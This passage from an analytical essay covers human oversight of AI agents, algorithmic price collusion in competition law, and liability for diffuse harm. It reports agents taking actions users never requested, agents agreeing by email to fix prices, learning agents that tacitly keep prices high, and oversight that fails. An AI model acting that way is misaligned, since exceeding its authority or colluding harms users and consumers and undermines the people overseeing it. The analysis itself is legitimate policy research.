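In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. That figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they evidently exercise judgement when they are asked less often and about the overall direction of the work.

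Yan studied everyday tasks, including purchases, which are closer to what a procurement agent does. In the simulation, 113 people without a software background each supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let 40% of these extra actions through. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many probably welcomed. Excluding that call, they let 32% through. About a third approved a $12 travel insurance policy or a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested.

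Another group could set rules in advance, such as never allowing the agent to spend money. They blocked fewer of the extra actions, apparently because they seldom set firm rules. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the extra actions that the agent asked about. Some of this group joined later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. They still reported feeling in control, which suggests that supervisors' confidence is a poor measure of how well they supervise.

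Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not explain what the action would do. Since every report involved damage, these numbers do not show how often automatic approval leads to damage. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of the company's usage data, found that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have changed how they supervised it rather than supervising it less.

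This evidence, all from coding or personal tasks, makes it likely that supervisors also approve prices and orders carelessly, but no comparable study has measured whether they do.

### Rules that require a human, and who takes the blame

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and shifts responsibility away from those who chose it. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that any proposed oversight works before relying on it.

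His cases come from government, where an official decides about one person at a time. Market agents make far more decisions, and each matters less, so his doubts about human ability probably apply even more strongly to them. A firm could meet a requirement for human approval by employing someone like Citigroup's trader to click OK.

A human operator can take the blame when an automated system over which they had little control fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples included the crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

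Elish's idea matters for external costs because a supervisor who takes the blame shields the deployer, which then has less reason to change the agent. The supervisor does not always take the blame. A trader's mistake set off Citigroup's accident, but the regulators treated it as a failure of the firm's controls and fined the firm. In an ordinary pricing dispute, with no such investigation, the product manager who set a price ceiling months ago would be easier to blame. Whether managers are also legally responsible depends on liability law.

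### What the Bank of England expects of supervisors

Sarah Breeden expressed doubts about keeping a human in the loop for every agent action in her June speech, *Agents of change* (2026). She said existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and thought that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed. She was discussing agents that shop and make payments as well as those that trade. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that firms had already told the Bank of England that the model was breaking down as they expanded their use of AI.

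In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said recent incidents had shown that agents become more likely to depart from the objectives their developers and users intended as they take on more complex tasks with little human involvement (*Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026). The Committee called for robust access controls and monitoring.

That advice suits accidents like Knight's, in which software does something its owner never wanted. It is much less useful against external costs, because an agent that keeps the price at £8 is doing what its user intended. Breeden came closer to this problem when she asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims as well as the firm's own.

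### Limits, alarms and samples

A common reply to these criticisms is that people should set limits, respond to alarms and inspect samples instead of approving individual actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight of each action as "already showing strain" and reports Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

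*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explains why asking a reviewer to approve fewer actions can be safer. Reviewers have limited attention, and each routine approval uses some of it. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them harmful. A reviewer who sees all 500 and catches 5% of the harmful ones, the late-session rate in Anthropic's experiment, will stop one every four days. If a filter sends the reviewer only the 20 riskiest actions, including four of the five harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 17% of those four, they will stop about two every three days. That is nearly three times as many, but more than four harmful actions a day still get through.

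Reviewers can find common faults with little effort by checking a random sample of an agent's actions. If 1% of the actions are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the reviewer also has to recognise the error, and if they notice only 13.6% of the errors they see, the chance of finding any falls to about a third. Sampling also catches errors only after the agent has acted, which is too late in a crash.

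Automatic limits are the strongest part of the reply because they work even when no one is paying attention. If Knight's unwanted positions had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed the account's $2 million limit within a second. A connected limit would have prevented almost all of the loss. Alarms are weaker because someone still has to respond to them.

Limits inside each firm are less useful when a crash comes from many agents, because each may be within its own limit. If falling prices push many firms to their loss limits at once, the limits can deepen the fall by forcing those firms to sell or stop buying. Someone has to watch the market as a whole, which is why exchanges also have market-wide halts.

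Overuse is easy to limit in principle, since a single line of code could hold the booking agent to 4,000 requests a day. But a supervisor acting for the deployer has no reason to set the limit below the more profitable 6,000. Supervisors are more likely to impose a limit where waste also costs the deployer money. A firm might well adopt a spending cap like the one in Long and colleagues' supply-chain experiment to reduce its own costs.

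High prices are the hardest problem for this kind of supervision to catch. In the headphones example from the first section, a price of £80 would not trigger the alarm set at £90, and a sample of individual prices would look normal. A more active supervisor could test the agent by charging less for a few weeks and comparing profits. If the price was high because the agent had never learned that undercutting is profitable, the supervisor would find that a lower price earns more and adopt it. If rivals' agents retaliated, the supervisor would see a loss and raise the price again.

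## Agreement and intent in competition and market-abuse law

A manager who tries a lower price, loses money when a rival's agent retaliates, and then goes back to £8 has probably broken no law, because the two shops made no agreement. If they had met and agreed on £8, customers would pay the same price, but the agreement would be a crime in the United States and could bring a large fine in Europe.

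### Why tacit collusion is lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. American courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints and require some form of agreement. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal in itself, so prosecutors and plaintiffs don't have to prove that prices rose.

European Union and British law also cover "concerted practices". In 1972 the EU's Court of Justice described these as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching a full agreement. In 1975 it accepted that a firm may still adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do.

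Secret agreements seldom leave direct evidence, so American courts also accept circumstantial evidence. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about casino hotels, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that plaintiffs must show more than prices that move together. They also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interests, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. In a market with few sellers, the first two factors may prove little, because a seller who expects rivals to notice and match a price cut has its own reason not to make one.

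The classic argument against also banning tacit collusion, made by the law professor Donald Turner in 1962, is that a court would have no sensible order to make. If a judge ordered the two shops to cut their price from £8 to £6, the order would be right only until costs or demand changed, and the court would then have to work out a new benchmark, like a price regulator. An order to ignore the rival's price would be worse, because competing shops look at each other's prices too. A shop's best price, (18 + p′)/4, depends on the rival's price p′, so a shop that obeyed the order could not respond when its rival cut its price.

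Richard Posner argued in 1969 that firms which hold back from competing because they expect the others to do the same have in effect agreed, and that penalties could deter them. But in 2015, as a judge, he rejected a claim that mobile phone companies had fixed the price of text messages, and treated tacit collusion as lawful.

### Intent in market manipulation

Much of the law on market manipulation depends on intent. American law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before it is executed. The main American ban on moving a share price by trading applies to people who trade to induce others to buy or sell.

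These rules suit someone like Navinder Sarao, who used a program to place orders he meant to cancel. They are harder to apply to the planning programs in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation, which bought and sold real holdings and profited from trend-followers without being told to mislead anyone. A prosecutor would have to look for an intent to mislead in the deployer, who may have wanted only to make money.

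European rules give more weight to effects. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU, covers trades and orders that are likely to give misleading signals or that hold a price at an artificial level. Regulators can impose administrative penalties without proving intent, but the EU's companion directive on criminal penalties requires it. A trader has a defence if the trade had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice.

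In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, Azzutti (2024) sets out four scenarios, ranging from people deliberately misusing a trading system to a system manipulating the market by itself. Azzutti finds significant gaps even in the European rules and proposes a definition of manipulation centred on harm. This would remove the need to look for a program's intentions, but someone would still have to decide which prices are artificial. In the earlier example, a price of £10.60 is clearly artificial because the share is worth £10 by assumption, but real investors disagree about what a share is worth.

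### Four kinds of algorithmic collusion

The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke introduced a widely used classification of algorithmic collusion, which the table follows.

| Situation | Present position |
|---|---|
| Software carries out a cartel that people agreed on | Illegal |
| Rivals take prices from one supplier's software | Illegal if they agreed to follow it; disputed when the evidence of agreement is indirect |
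| A firm programs its agent to anticipate how rivals will respond | Generally lawful |
| Agents learn by themselves to keep prices high | Generally lawful |

The fast and slow online shops described earlier show why anticipating a rival is usually lawful. The slow shop charges £6.29 because it knows the fast one will respond, but neither has promised the other anything.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement. But in 1984 an appeals court ruled against it in a case over makers of petrol additives whose practices had made it easier to keep their prices aligned, because the Commission had shown neither an anticompetitive purpose nor the lack of a legitimate business reason.

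When the vending-machine agents agreed by email not to sell below $2.15, they produced the kind of evidence that prosecutors look for. A court would still have to decide whether a deployer who asked only for profit is bound by its agent's agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors suggest that the Commission would hold the firm responsible, because they compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's control. An American criminal case would be harder, because the Supreme Court has required proof of intent in criminal antitrust cases since 1978.

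### Posters and package holidays

The simplest cases involve software that carried out a human plan. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of posters sold on Amazon. He had agreed on prices with other sellers and written code to keep his own prices in line. A year later, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's British site and had used repricing software to stick to the agreement. In both cases the software made the agreement easier to keep, but the authorities had ordinary evidence that people had made it.

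European law may require very little communication between companies to find a concerted practice, as a Lithuanian case shows. The operator of Eturas, an online booking system, messaged the travel agencies that used it to say that it would cap discounts at 3%. The agencies had not discussed the cap with one another. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that a national court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly. The court also ruled that sending the message was not enough to prove that an agency had read it.

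### One pricing program in two casino towns

Two American appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about Cendyn's hotel software. In both, guests alleged that casino hotels had accepted the software's recommended room rates about 90% of the time.

In the Ninth Circuit case *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip first alleged that the hotels had agreed with one another to follow a supplier's pricing software. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the supplier is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors forms the rim. The guests later dropped that claim and argued that the hotels' separate software licences, taken together, had raised prices.

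The court rejected this argument. Hotels that hire the same market research firm may all learn that guests will pay for a late check-out, but each still wants to win customers from the others. In the court's view, the same was true of hotels that buy the same pricing advice. The licences did not require any hotel to accept a price or stop it from using other software, and the guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The judges said that sharing confidential data might change their analysis, and they left open whether a firm may give an outsider binding control of its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reported.

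In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar case about hotels in Atlantic City. These guests did allege a conspiracy among the hotels, and said that the software combined current, confidential data from all the hotels. They also pointed out that in 2022 the hotels together rented out 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

A casino hotel has an unusual reason to fill its rooms, because guests also gamble. Suppose it rents 600 rooms a night at $150 and could rent 680 at $130. The lower rate would reduce room revenue by $1,600, and cleaning the extra rooms would cost another $1,600. But if each of the 80 extra guests brought the casino $70, the hotel would earn $2,400 more overall. The court concluded that refusing to cut rates in such conditions supported an inference of collusion, and said "we can think of no other explanation".

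The court itself had described another explanation a few pages earlier. If rival hotels matched the cut immediately, the extra guests might never arrive, and the hotel would lose $12,000 by letting the same 600 rooms at the lower rate. A hotel could foresee that without any agreement with its rivals. The allegation of pooled confidential data is therefore the stronger part of the case. At this stage the guests needed only a plausible claim, but they will have to prove much more later. Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) stresses that the court did not decide how the software worked or whether anyone had broken the law.

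The courts also differed over what it means for a hotel to keep the final say on prices. The Ninth Circuit treated the freedom to reject a recommendation as a sign that the licence restrained nobody. The Third Circuit held that firms can fix prices even if they sometimes depart from them, and saw a 90% acceptance rate as evidence of an agreement. The Atlantic City guests had also alleged that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode its prices. On the Third Circuit's reasoning, a firm gains little legal protection from a nominal supervisor who could change a price but rarely does.

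The rulings may conflict less than their results suggest. Willkie's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) identifies a potential split between the courts, and Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit as breaking from the Ninth. But Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) points out that the Las Vegas guests had abandoned the conspiracy claim on which the Atlantic City guests succeeded, so the Ninth Circuit did not address it. The Las Vegas guests also had not alleged that the software pooled data.

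### RealPage and rents

The US Justice Department sued RealPage, a rent-setting software company, in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the complaint alleged that landlords had agreed to share confidential data through the software and to use it to align their prices. Rules in the software, called "guardrails", overrode its normal calculations in ways that tended to raise rents. Competing landlords also discussed pricing at meetings that RealPage held for its users.

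RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, 2025), and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026. The software can now generally use only a landlord's own data and public information to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease. Landlords must choose their own settings for accepting recommendations automatically, and a monitor will check compliance for three years.

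Greystar, one of the property managers, accepted a separate court order in March 2026, also without admitting wrongdoing. The *Final Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina bars Greystar from agreeing with other landlords, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product.

The RealPage settlement can make collusion harder by keeping data confidential. For example, competitors cannot retaliate against a landlord who offers a new tenant a month's free rent if their software cannot see the offer. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* was therefore too harsh in saying that the settlement gives algorithmic price-fixing a green light. But advertised rents remain public, and the simulated programs that learned to keep prices high in Calvano and colleagues' experiment used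 only each other's past prices. The settlement would not stop separate agents from doing the same with advertised rents.

### New laws in California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, amended the state's main competition law. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing anyone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. Plaintiffs suing under the state's competition law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, which makes it harder for defendants to have a case dismissed early.

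The definition is broad enough that it might include a language model two shops both use to set prices in response to their competitors. But the shops would break the law only if there were also an agreement or coercion. In Lee's experiment, two agents built on Gemini both opened at 3.00, and that alone would not be an agreement or coercion.

New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, covers only housing but goes further. It applies to software that collects rents, occupancy levels or lease details from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends rents or lease terms. A company may not knowingly or recklessly supply such software to coordinate landlords, and a landlord may not knowingly or recklessly follow its recommendations. In effect, proof that landlords used the software this way replaces proof that they made an agreement. RealPage sued over the law in November 2025, arguing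 that its recommendations are speech protected by the US Constitution.

Both laws are aimed at shared software, so they would probably not cover two landlords whose separately built agents learn from public listings to keep rents high.

### Whether the legal test should change

Goldstein thinks regulators look for communication or intent because people find it hard to collude without them. Learning agents can collude, and even manipulate prices, without either, so Goldstein suggests that the legal approach may need to change where agents trade.

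Goldstein's account of why the law requires communication is only partly right. Pairs of human sellers often colluded tacitly in laboratory experiments, and Turner's argument did not depend on tacit collusion being rare. Courts tolerated it largely because they had no workable remedy. Software may make a remedy possible, and that supports Goldstein's conclusion better than his own reasoning does. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington pointed out that a court cannot read a manager's strategy but can examine a program, or feed it a series of prices and see how it responds. The court could then ban a program that punishes price cuts without having to set anyone's price.

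Simulations strongly support the claim that agents can collude without communicating, but the claim is much less certain for real markets. At German petrol stations, for example, researchers could not observe what the software had learned. This uncertainty is a reason to give regulators better access to pricing software before rewriting the rules on liability.

If the test does change, one option is to judge the outcome and penalise firms whose agents keep prices above the competitive benchmark. This would catch high prices whatever their cause, including programs that have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. But it would also catch the fast and slow shops, which charge more than £6 although each is doing the best it can. In real markets the benchmark is also only an estimate, so the test would make mistakes. Suppose agents are colluding in 20 of 1,000 markets. A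 test that identifies 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 49 markets without collusion, nearly three-quarters of all the markets it flagged.

Harrington instead proposed making it illegal to use certain kinds of pricing algorithm, so that a firm would break the law by choosing such a program. A firm whose agent never retaliates would not be liable under this rule, however high its prices. The rule would therefore miss much of the harm if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right that the simulated programs kept prices high without really deterring price cuts.

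Opponents of both proposals argue that these would punish intelligent but lawful pricing. The Ninth Circuit said that pricing rooms to maximise profit "is how one competes". Better software can also make collusion less stable. The Third Circuit cites research in which Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker found that accurate demand forecasts increase firms' temptation to undercut each other when customers are willing to pay a lot.

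The objection defeats a simple outcome test but is weaker against a ban on retaliation. In the two-shop market, a shop that cares only about today's profit cuts its price by 25p when its rival cuts by £1. A program that cuts by £1.50 is giving up profit today, presumably to discourage its rival. A program that cuts by exactly £1 is harder to judge, because shops have long promised to match competitors' prices and customers generally like it. To make a ban workable, its drafters would have to decide whether matching counts as retaliation, and in a real market nobody knows what the competitive response would be.

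Competition authorities have so far mostly applied existing rules. When the Justice Department settled with RealPage, Abigail Slater, then head of its antitrust division, said competing companies "must make independent pricing decisions", according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. Two agents that each learn separately to charge £8 arguably meet that standard.

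Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and impose remedies without finding that any firm broke the law, and Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. High prices could then justify an investigation without being treated as proof of guilt. This approach suits cases involving learning agents better than a new offence would, since a deployer may not have known what its agent was doing. However, such investigations can take years and do not compensate customers for what they have already paid.

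## Liability for harm that is spread thinly

A market investigation may lower future prices, but customers who have already overpaid get money back only if somebody is liable, meaning legally required to pay for the harm. A firm that expects to pay for any damage its agent does will consider that damage before deploying the agent, so liability can internalise the cost as well as compensate the victims. For this to work, the expected payment must be about as large as the harm, which is hard to arrange when several firms' agents cause the harm together and thousands of people each lose a few pence.

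### Careful use and heavy use

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell showed that either rule can lead a firm to take the right amount of care, but only strict liability also leads it to do the right amount of the activity. For example, a careful driver pays nothing under negligence for the accidents that careful driving still causes, so the rule gives the driver no reason to drive less.

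The same applies to the booking agent described earlier. It earns its deployer 12n − n² pounds a day from n thousand requests, and each thousand costs the site's other users £4. Suppose that sending the requests at quiet times would cost the deployer £1 per thousand and halve the harm to £2, and that a court would find the deployer negligent if it didn't do so. Under negligence, the deployer takes this precaution but ignores the remaining £2 of harm, which it would also have to pay for under strict liability.

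| Rule | Requests a day | Profit before compensation | Harm to other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 6,000 | £36 | £24 | £12 |
| Negligence | 5,500 | £30.25 | £11 | £19.25 |
| Strict liability | 4,500 | £29.25 | £9 | £20.25 |

Most of the improvement here comes from the extra care, which a negligence rule already produces. Strict liability adds another £1 by removing 1,000 requests that together earned the deployer £1 and cost the other users £2.

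Shavell's result assumes that courts cannot easily judge how much of an activity is too much. This holds for driving, but a server log records every request, so a court could in principle treat the last 1,000 requests as careless. It would still need to know what those requests were worth to the deployer. Strict liability instead requires a good measure of the harm, and it gives victims less reason to protect themselves. A site that could recover the cost of every slow page might not install a cheap cache.

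### How large a penalty has to be

Few firms pay for all the harm they do, because authorities and victims miss many cases. In the market where each unit costs £20 to make, agents that hold the price at £60 earn their deployers £1,600 a day and cost buyers £2,400. If the deployers have a one-in-five chance of getting caught, a £1,600 penalty costs them £320 on average, so they keep £1,280 of the profit.

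The remedy, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work, is to divide the gain or the harm by the chance of getting caught. For each day of high prices, a penalty of 1,600/0.2 = £8,000 would remove the deployers' gain, and a penalty of 2,400/0.2 = £12,000 would make them pay for the expected harm.

At £8,000 the deployers only break even, so collusion becomes profitable again if the true chance is slightly below one in five. At £12,000 it stays unprofitable until the chance falls below about 13%. The two penalties also have different effects on useful arrangements. Suppose the sellers' arrangement cut the unit cost from £20 to £6, and they charged their most profitable price, £53. They would gain £2,209 a day and buyers would lose £2,095.50, so society would be slightly better off. A penalty based on the harm would allow this arrangement, but one designed to remove the gain would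 stop it.

American law lets buyers recover three times the overcharge from a cartel. In the £60 market, the overcharge is £40 on each of 40 units, or £1,600, so trebled damages are £4,800. With a one-in-five chance of paying, the cartel expects to lose £960, which is less than the overcharge it collected, so collusion remains profitable unless fines or prison make up the difference. The damages exclude the £800 lost on units that nobody bought, because people who gave up on buying have no overcharge to recover.

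A higher chance of detection reduces the penalty required. The FCA plans to automate more of its supervision with AI and intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. If such tools raised the chance of detection to one in two, a penalty of £4,800 would cover the expected harm. But multiplying the penalty doesn't help when the conduct is lawful, as most tacit collusion is.

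### When no single agent caused the harm

Courts usually ask whether the victim would have escaped the harm if the defendant had acted properly. The fund described earlier owes £7,800 and may borrow up to 80% of the value of its 1,000 shares, so it has to start selling once the share price drops below £9.75. If ten firms' agents each push the price down by 10p, it falls from £10 to £9 and the fund has to sell. Yet each firm can truthfully say that without its agent the price would still have fallen to £9.10, and the fund would have had to sell anyway.

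One option is to divide the loss among firms by market share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued drug manufacturers over cancers they blamed on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and the women could not find out whose pills their mothers took. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of sales. Exchange records show how much each firm sold and when, so they could support a similar division based on each firm's contribution to the harm.

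Dividing liability into shares that add up to the victims' loss does not always give each firm the right incentive. Suppose N agents on a congested website cost its other users N² pounds a day. Ten agents do £100 of harm, and an equal split charges each deployer £10. But withdrawing one agent would reduce the harm by £19, to £81. Charging each deployer £19 would correct the incentive, but it would raise £190, nearly twice what the victims lost. A court that awards compensation has no obvious reason to collect the extra £90.

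Dividing the loss is harder still when agents pass work and information to one another. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, warned that a flaw in one agent can spread errors through several others, making it hard to find the source or decide who is responsible.

### Small losses and purely economic ones

Suppose 100,000 buyers have each overpaid by £24. Nobody would spend £100 to claim that back, but a joint claim that cost £500,000 would leave them £19 each. In a class action, one claimant sues for everyone in the same position. Since 2015, Britain has allowed class actions that automatically include everyone who does not opt out, but only for breaches of competition law. The payments can be small. A claim against Mastercard on behalf of more than 40 million people, once put at £14 billion, settled for £200 million, or less than £5 each.

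Even a perfectly efficient class action would not help the other users of the booking site. At 6,000 requests a day, they lose a total of £24 a day, or less than £9,000 a year, which would not pay for much of a lawyer's time. A regulator can act for them because it can fine a deployer without identifying any victims, and the fine deters equally well no matter who receives the money. But the fine does not compensate the victims, just as the fines that British regulators imposed on Citigroup did not repay the investors who had sold during the dip.

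Many victims would also lose in court because of the kind of loss they suffered. Tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts, often does not compensate pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), workmen had carelessly cut a cable that supplied power to a steel factory. The English Court of Appeal allowed the factory to recover £368 for metal damaged in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal, but not the £1,767 of profit it lost on four further batches that it had no power to melt.

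Overpriced goods, forced sales and slow websites nearly always cause losses like the steel factory's £1,767 in lost profit. Courts generally reject claims for such losses because they worry that the claims would have no natural limit. The rule also has some economic justification, since customers who could not buy from the factory may have bought from its competitors, in which case its lost profit was their gain. But the rule also blocks claims for losses that benefit nobody else, such as time wasted waiting for a web page.

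Competition and securities laws fill part of the gap by creating rights to recover economic losses, so victims of a cartel or of some kinds of market manipulation do not need to rely on tort. No comparable statute covers congestion. The booking site could perhaps sue the deployer for breaking its terms of use, but the other users have no contract with the deployer.

### Firms that cannot pay

Shavell described another obstacle in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a trading firm with assets of £1 million runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing £50 million of harm. The expected harm is £500,000 a year, but the firm can lose no more than its £1 million, so it expects to pay only £10,000 a year and has far too little reason to be careful. Knight Capital's own trading losses nearly bankrupted it, so it would have had little left to pay a large claim from outsiders.

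Compulsory insurance would bring the £500,000 back into the firm's accounts as a premium. An insurer would also have a reason to check whether the firm had connected its position limits to its trading software, and to charge less if it had. But agents may fail together. An insurer that covers 1,000 such firms can expect about ten claims a year if their accidents are independent. If all the firms rent the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer may see no claims for decades and then 1,000 in an afternoon, worth £50 billion. It would have to hold a great deal of capital to cover that loss or exclude the risk from its policies.

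Regulators can instead require deployers to hold more capital, or to post a bond that they forfeit if their agent does harm. Either would make the threat of liability more credible, but both tie up money, which large firms can spare more easily. A rule that kept small competitors out of a market could itself help keep prices high.

### Who should pay

Liability could sensibly fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). For market agents, this is usually the deployer, which sets the agent's goal and limits, decides how heavily to use it, and keeps the profit.

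The model's developer may be better placed to correct a tendency that every copy shares. In Lee's experiment, all the Gemini agents opened at 3.00, and no individual shop could have changed that for the others. The developer probably also has more money than most of its customers, but it does not see their markets and cannot tell whether £8 is a high price for a particular product. Which of them is liable matters less where deployer and developer can easily adjust their contract, because a developer that had to pay £4 for every thousand requests would charge its customers about £4 more.

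A platform, such as an exchange or a booking site, can count all the agents using it and slow them down, though it may earn fees from their activity. The named manager is the worst source of compensation, since few people could pay £12,000 for each day of high prices. Personal liability might still make a manager more careful.

If the law makes more than one party liable, their payments have to add up to the harm. A deployer and a developer that each expected to pay for all the harm would together treat every £1 of damage as £2. Courts often deal with this by letting the victim collect in full from one defendant, which then claims a contribution from the others.

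### Objective standards and named managers

Courts need a standard for judging what an agent did. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that rules based on intent could let people escape liability by using software that has no intentions. They would judge AI programs by objective standards. Courts could presume that a program intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could decide whether it behaved with reasonable care. In either case, liability would fall on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program.

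The case for applying objective standards to AI agents is strongest where the law already has a standard for human conduct. A firm whose employee cancelled thousands of misleading orders could be liable, and it is hard to see why replacing the employee with a program should protect the firm. Objective standards are less useful for high prices, because a court would have to decide what a reasonable pricing agent charges.

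Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee applied a similar principle to people in his May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, stressing that the views were his own and that he was describing possible future agents. As with a human trading desk, he said, "the buck stops with the manager". Explanations of how a neural network behaves are simplifications, and Hall would not excuse a manager because the model had departed from its simplified description. A manager who picks a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for any problem that the difference causes. On this view, a manager answers for the model's opacity as well as for careless monitoring, a standard close to strict liability.

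Britain already has a system for naming such managers, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* explains that named individuals answer for defined parts of the business and must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to manage them. They may delegate the work. The test is therefore closer to negligence than to Hall's standard. A product manager at an online shop faces no equivalent regime.

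The regime includes no prescribed responsibility for AI, so firms decide which manager answers for it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The FCA's David Geale has said that individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers, according to Aveni, a compliance software company. It is less clear what those individuals must do to avoid being held responsible. Sheldon Mills has asked what would count as reasonable steps when a model changes weekly and contains parts the firm does not control. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of accountability and assurance it expects (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

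The FCA gave part of an answer on 24 November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. They should also consider what liabilities they take on by accepting payments that a customer's agent has ordered. A manager can use that list to prepare for an inspection, but it doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

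The FCA's expectations also rest heavily on the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to avoid foreseeable harm to their retail customers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that firms must establish how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have delegated. These requirements protect people who deal with the firm, but they do much less for the owner of a fund that had to sell because the agent of a firm they have no dealings with moved the price.

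### European and American proposals

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. Victims can recover for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the loss of data that they do not use professionally. They cannot recover for pure economic loss. The directive could therefore help someone whose family photographs were deleted by a shopping agent, but not someone who overpaid for headphones or lost money in a market crash.

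The European Commission proposed a second law in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which might have reached further. It covered claims based on fault and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. National law would still have decided which kinds of loss victims could recover, so the directive's effect on market harms would have varied by country. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents involving AI agents.

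The most ambitious proposal in the United States is the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House of Representatives outlined on 19 November 2026. The discussion draft that followed would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

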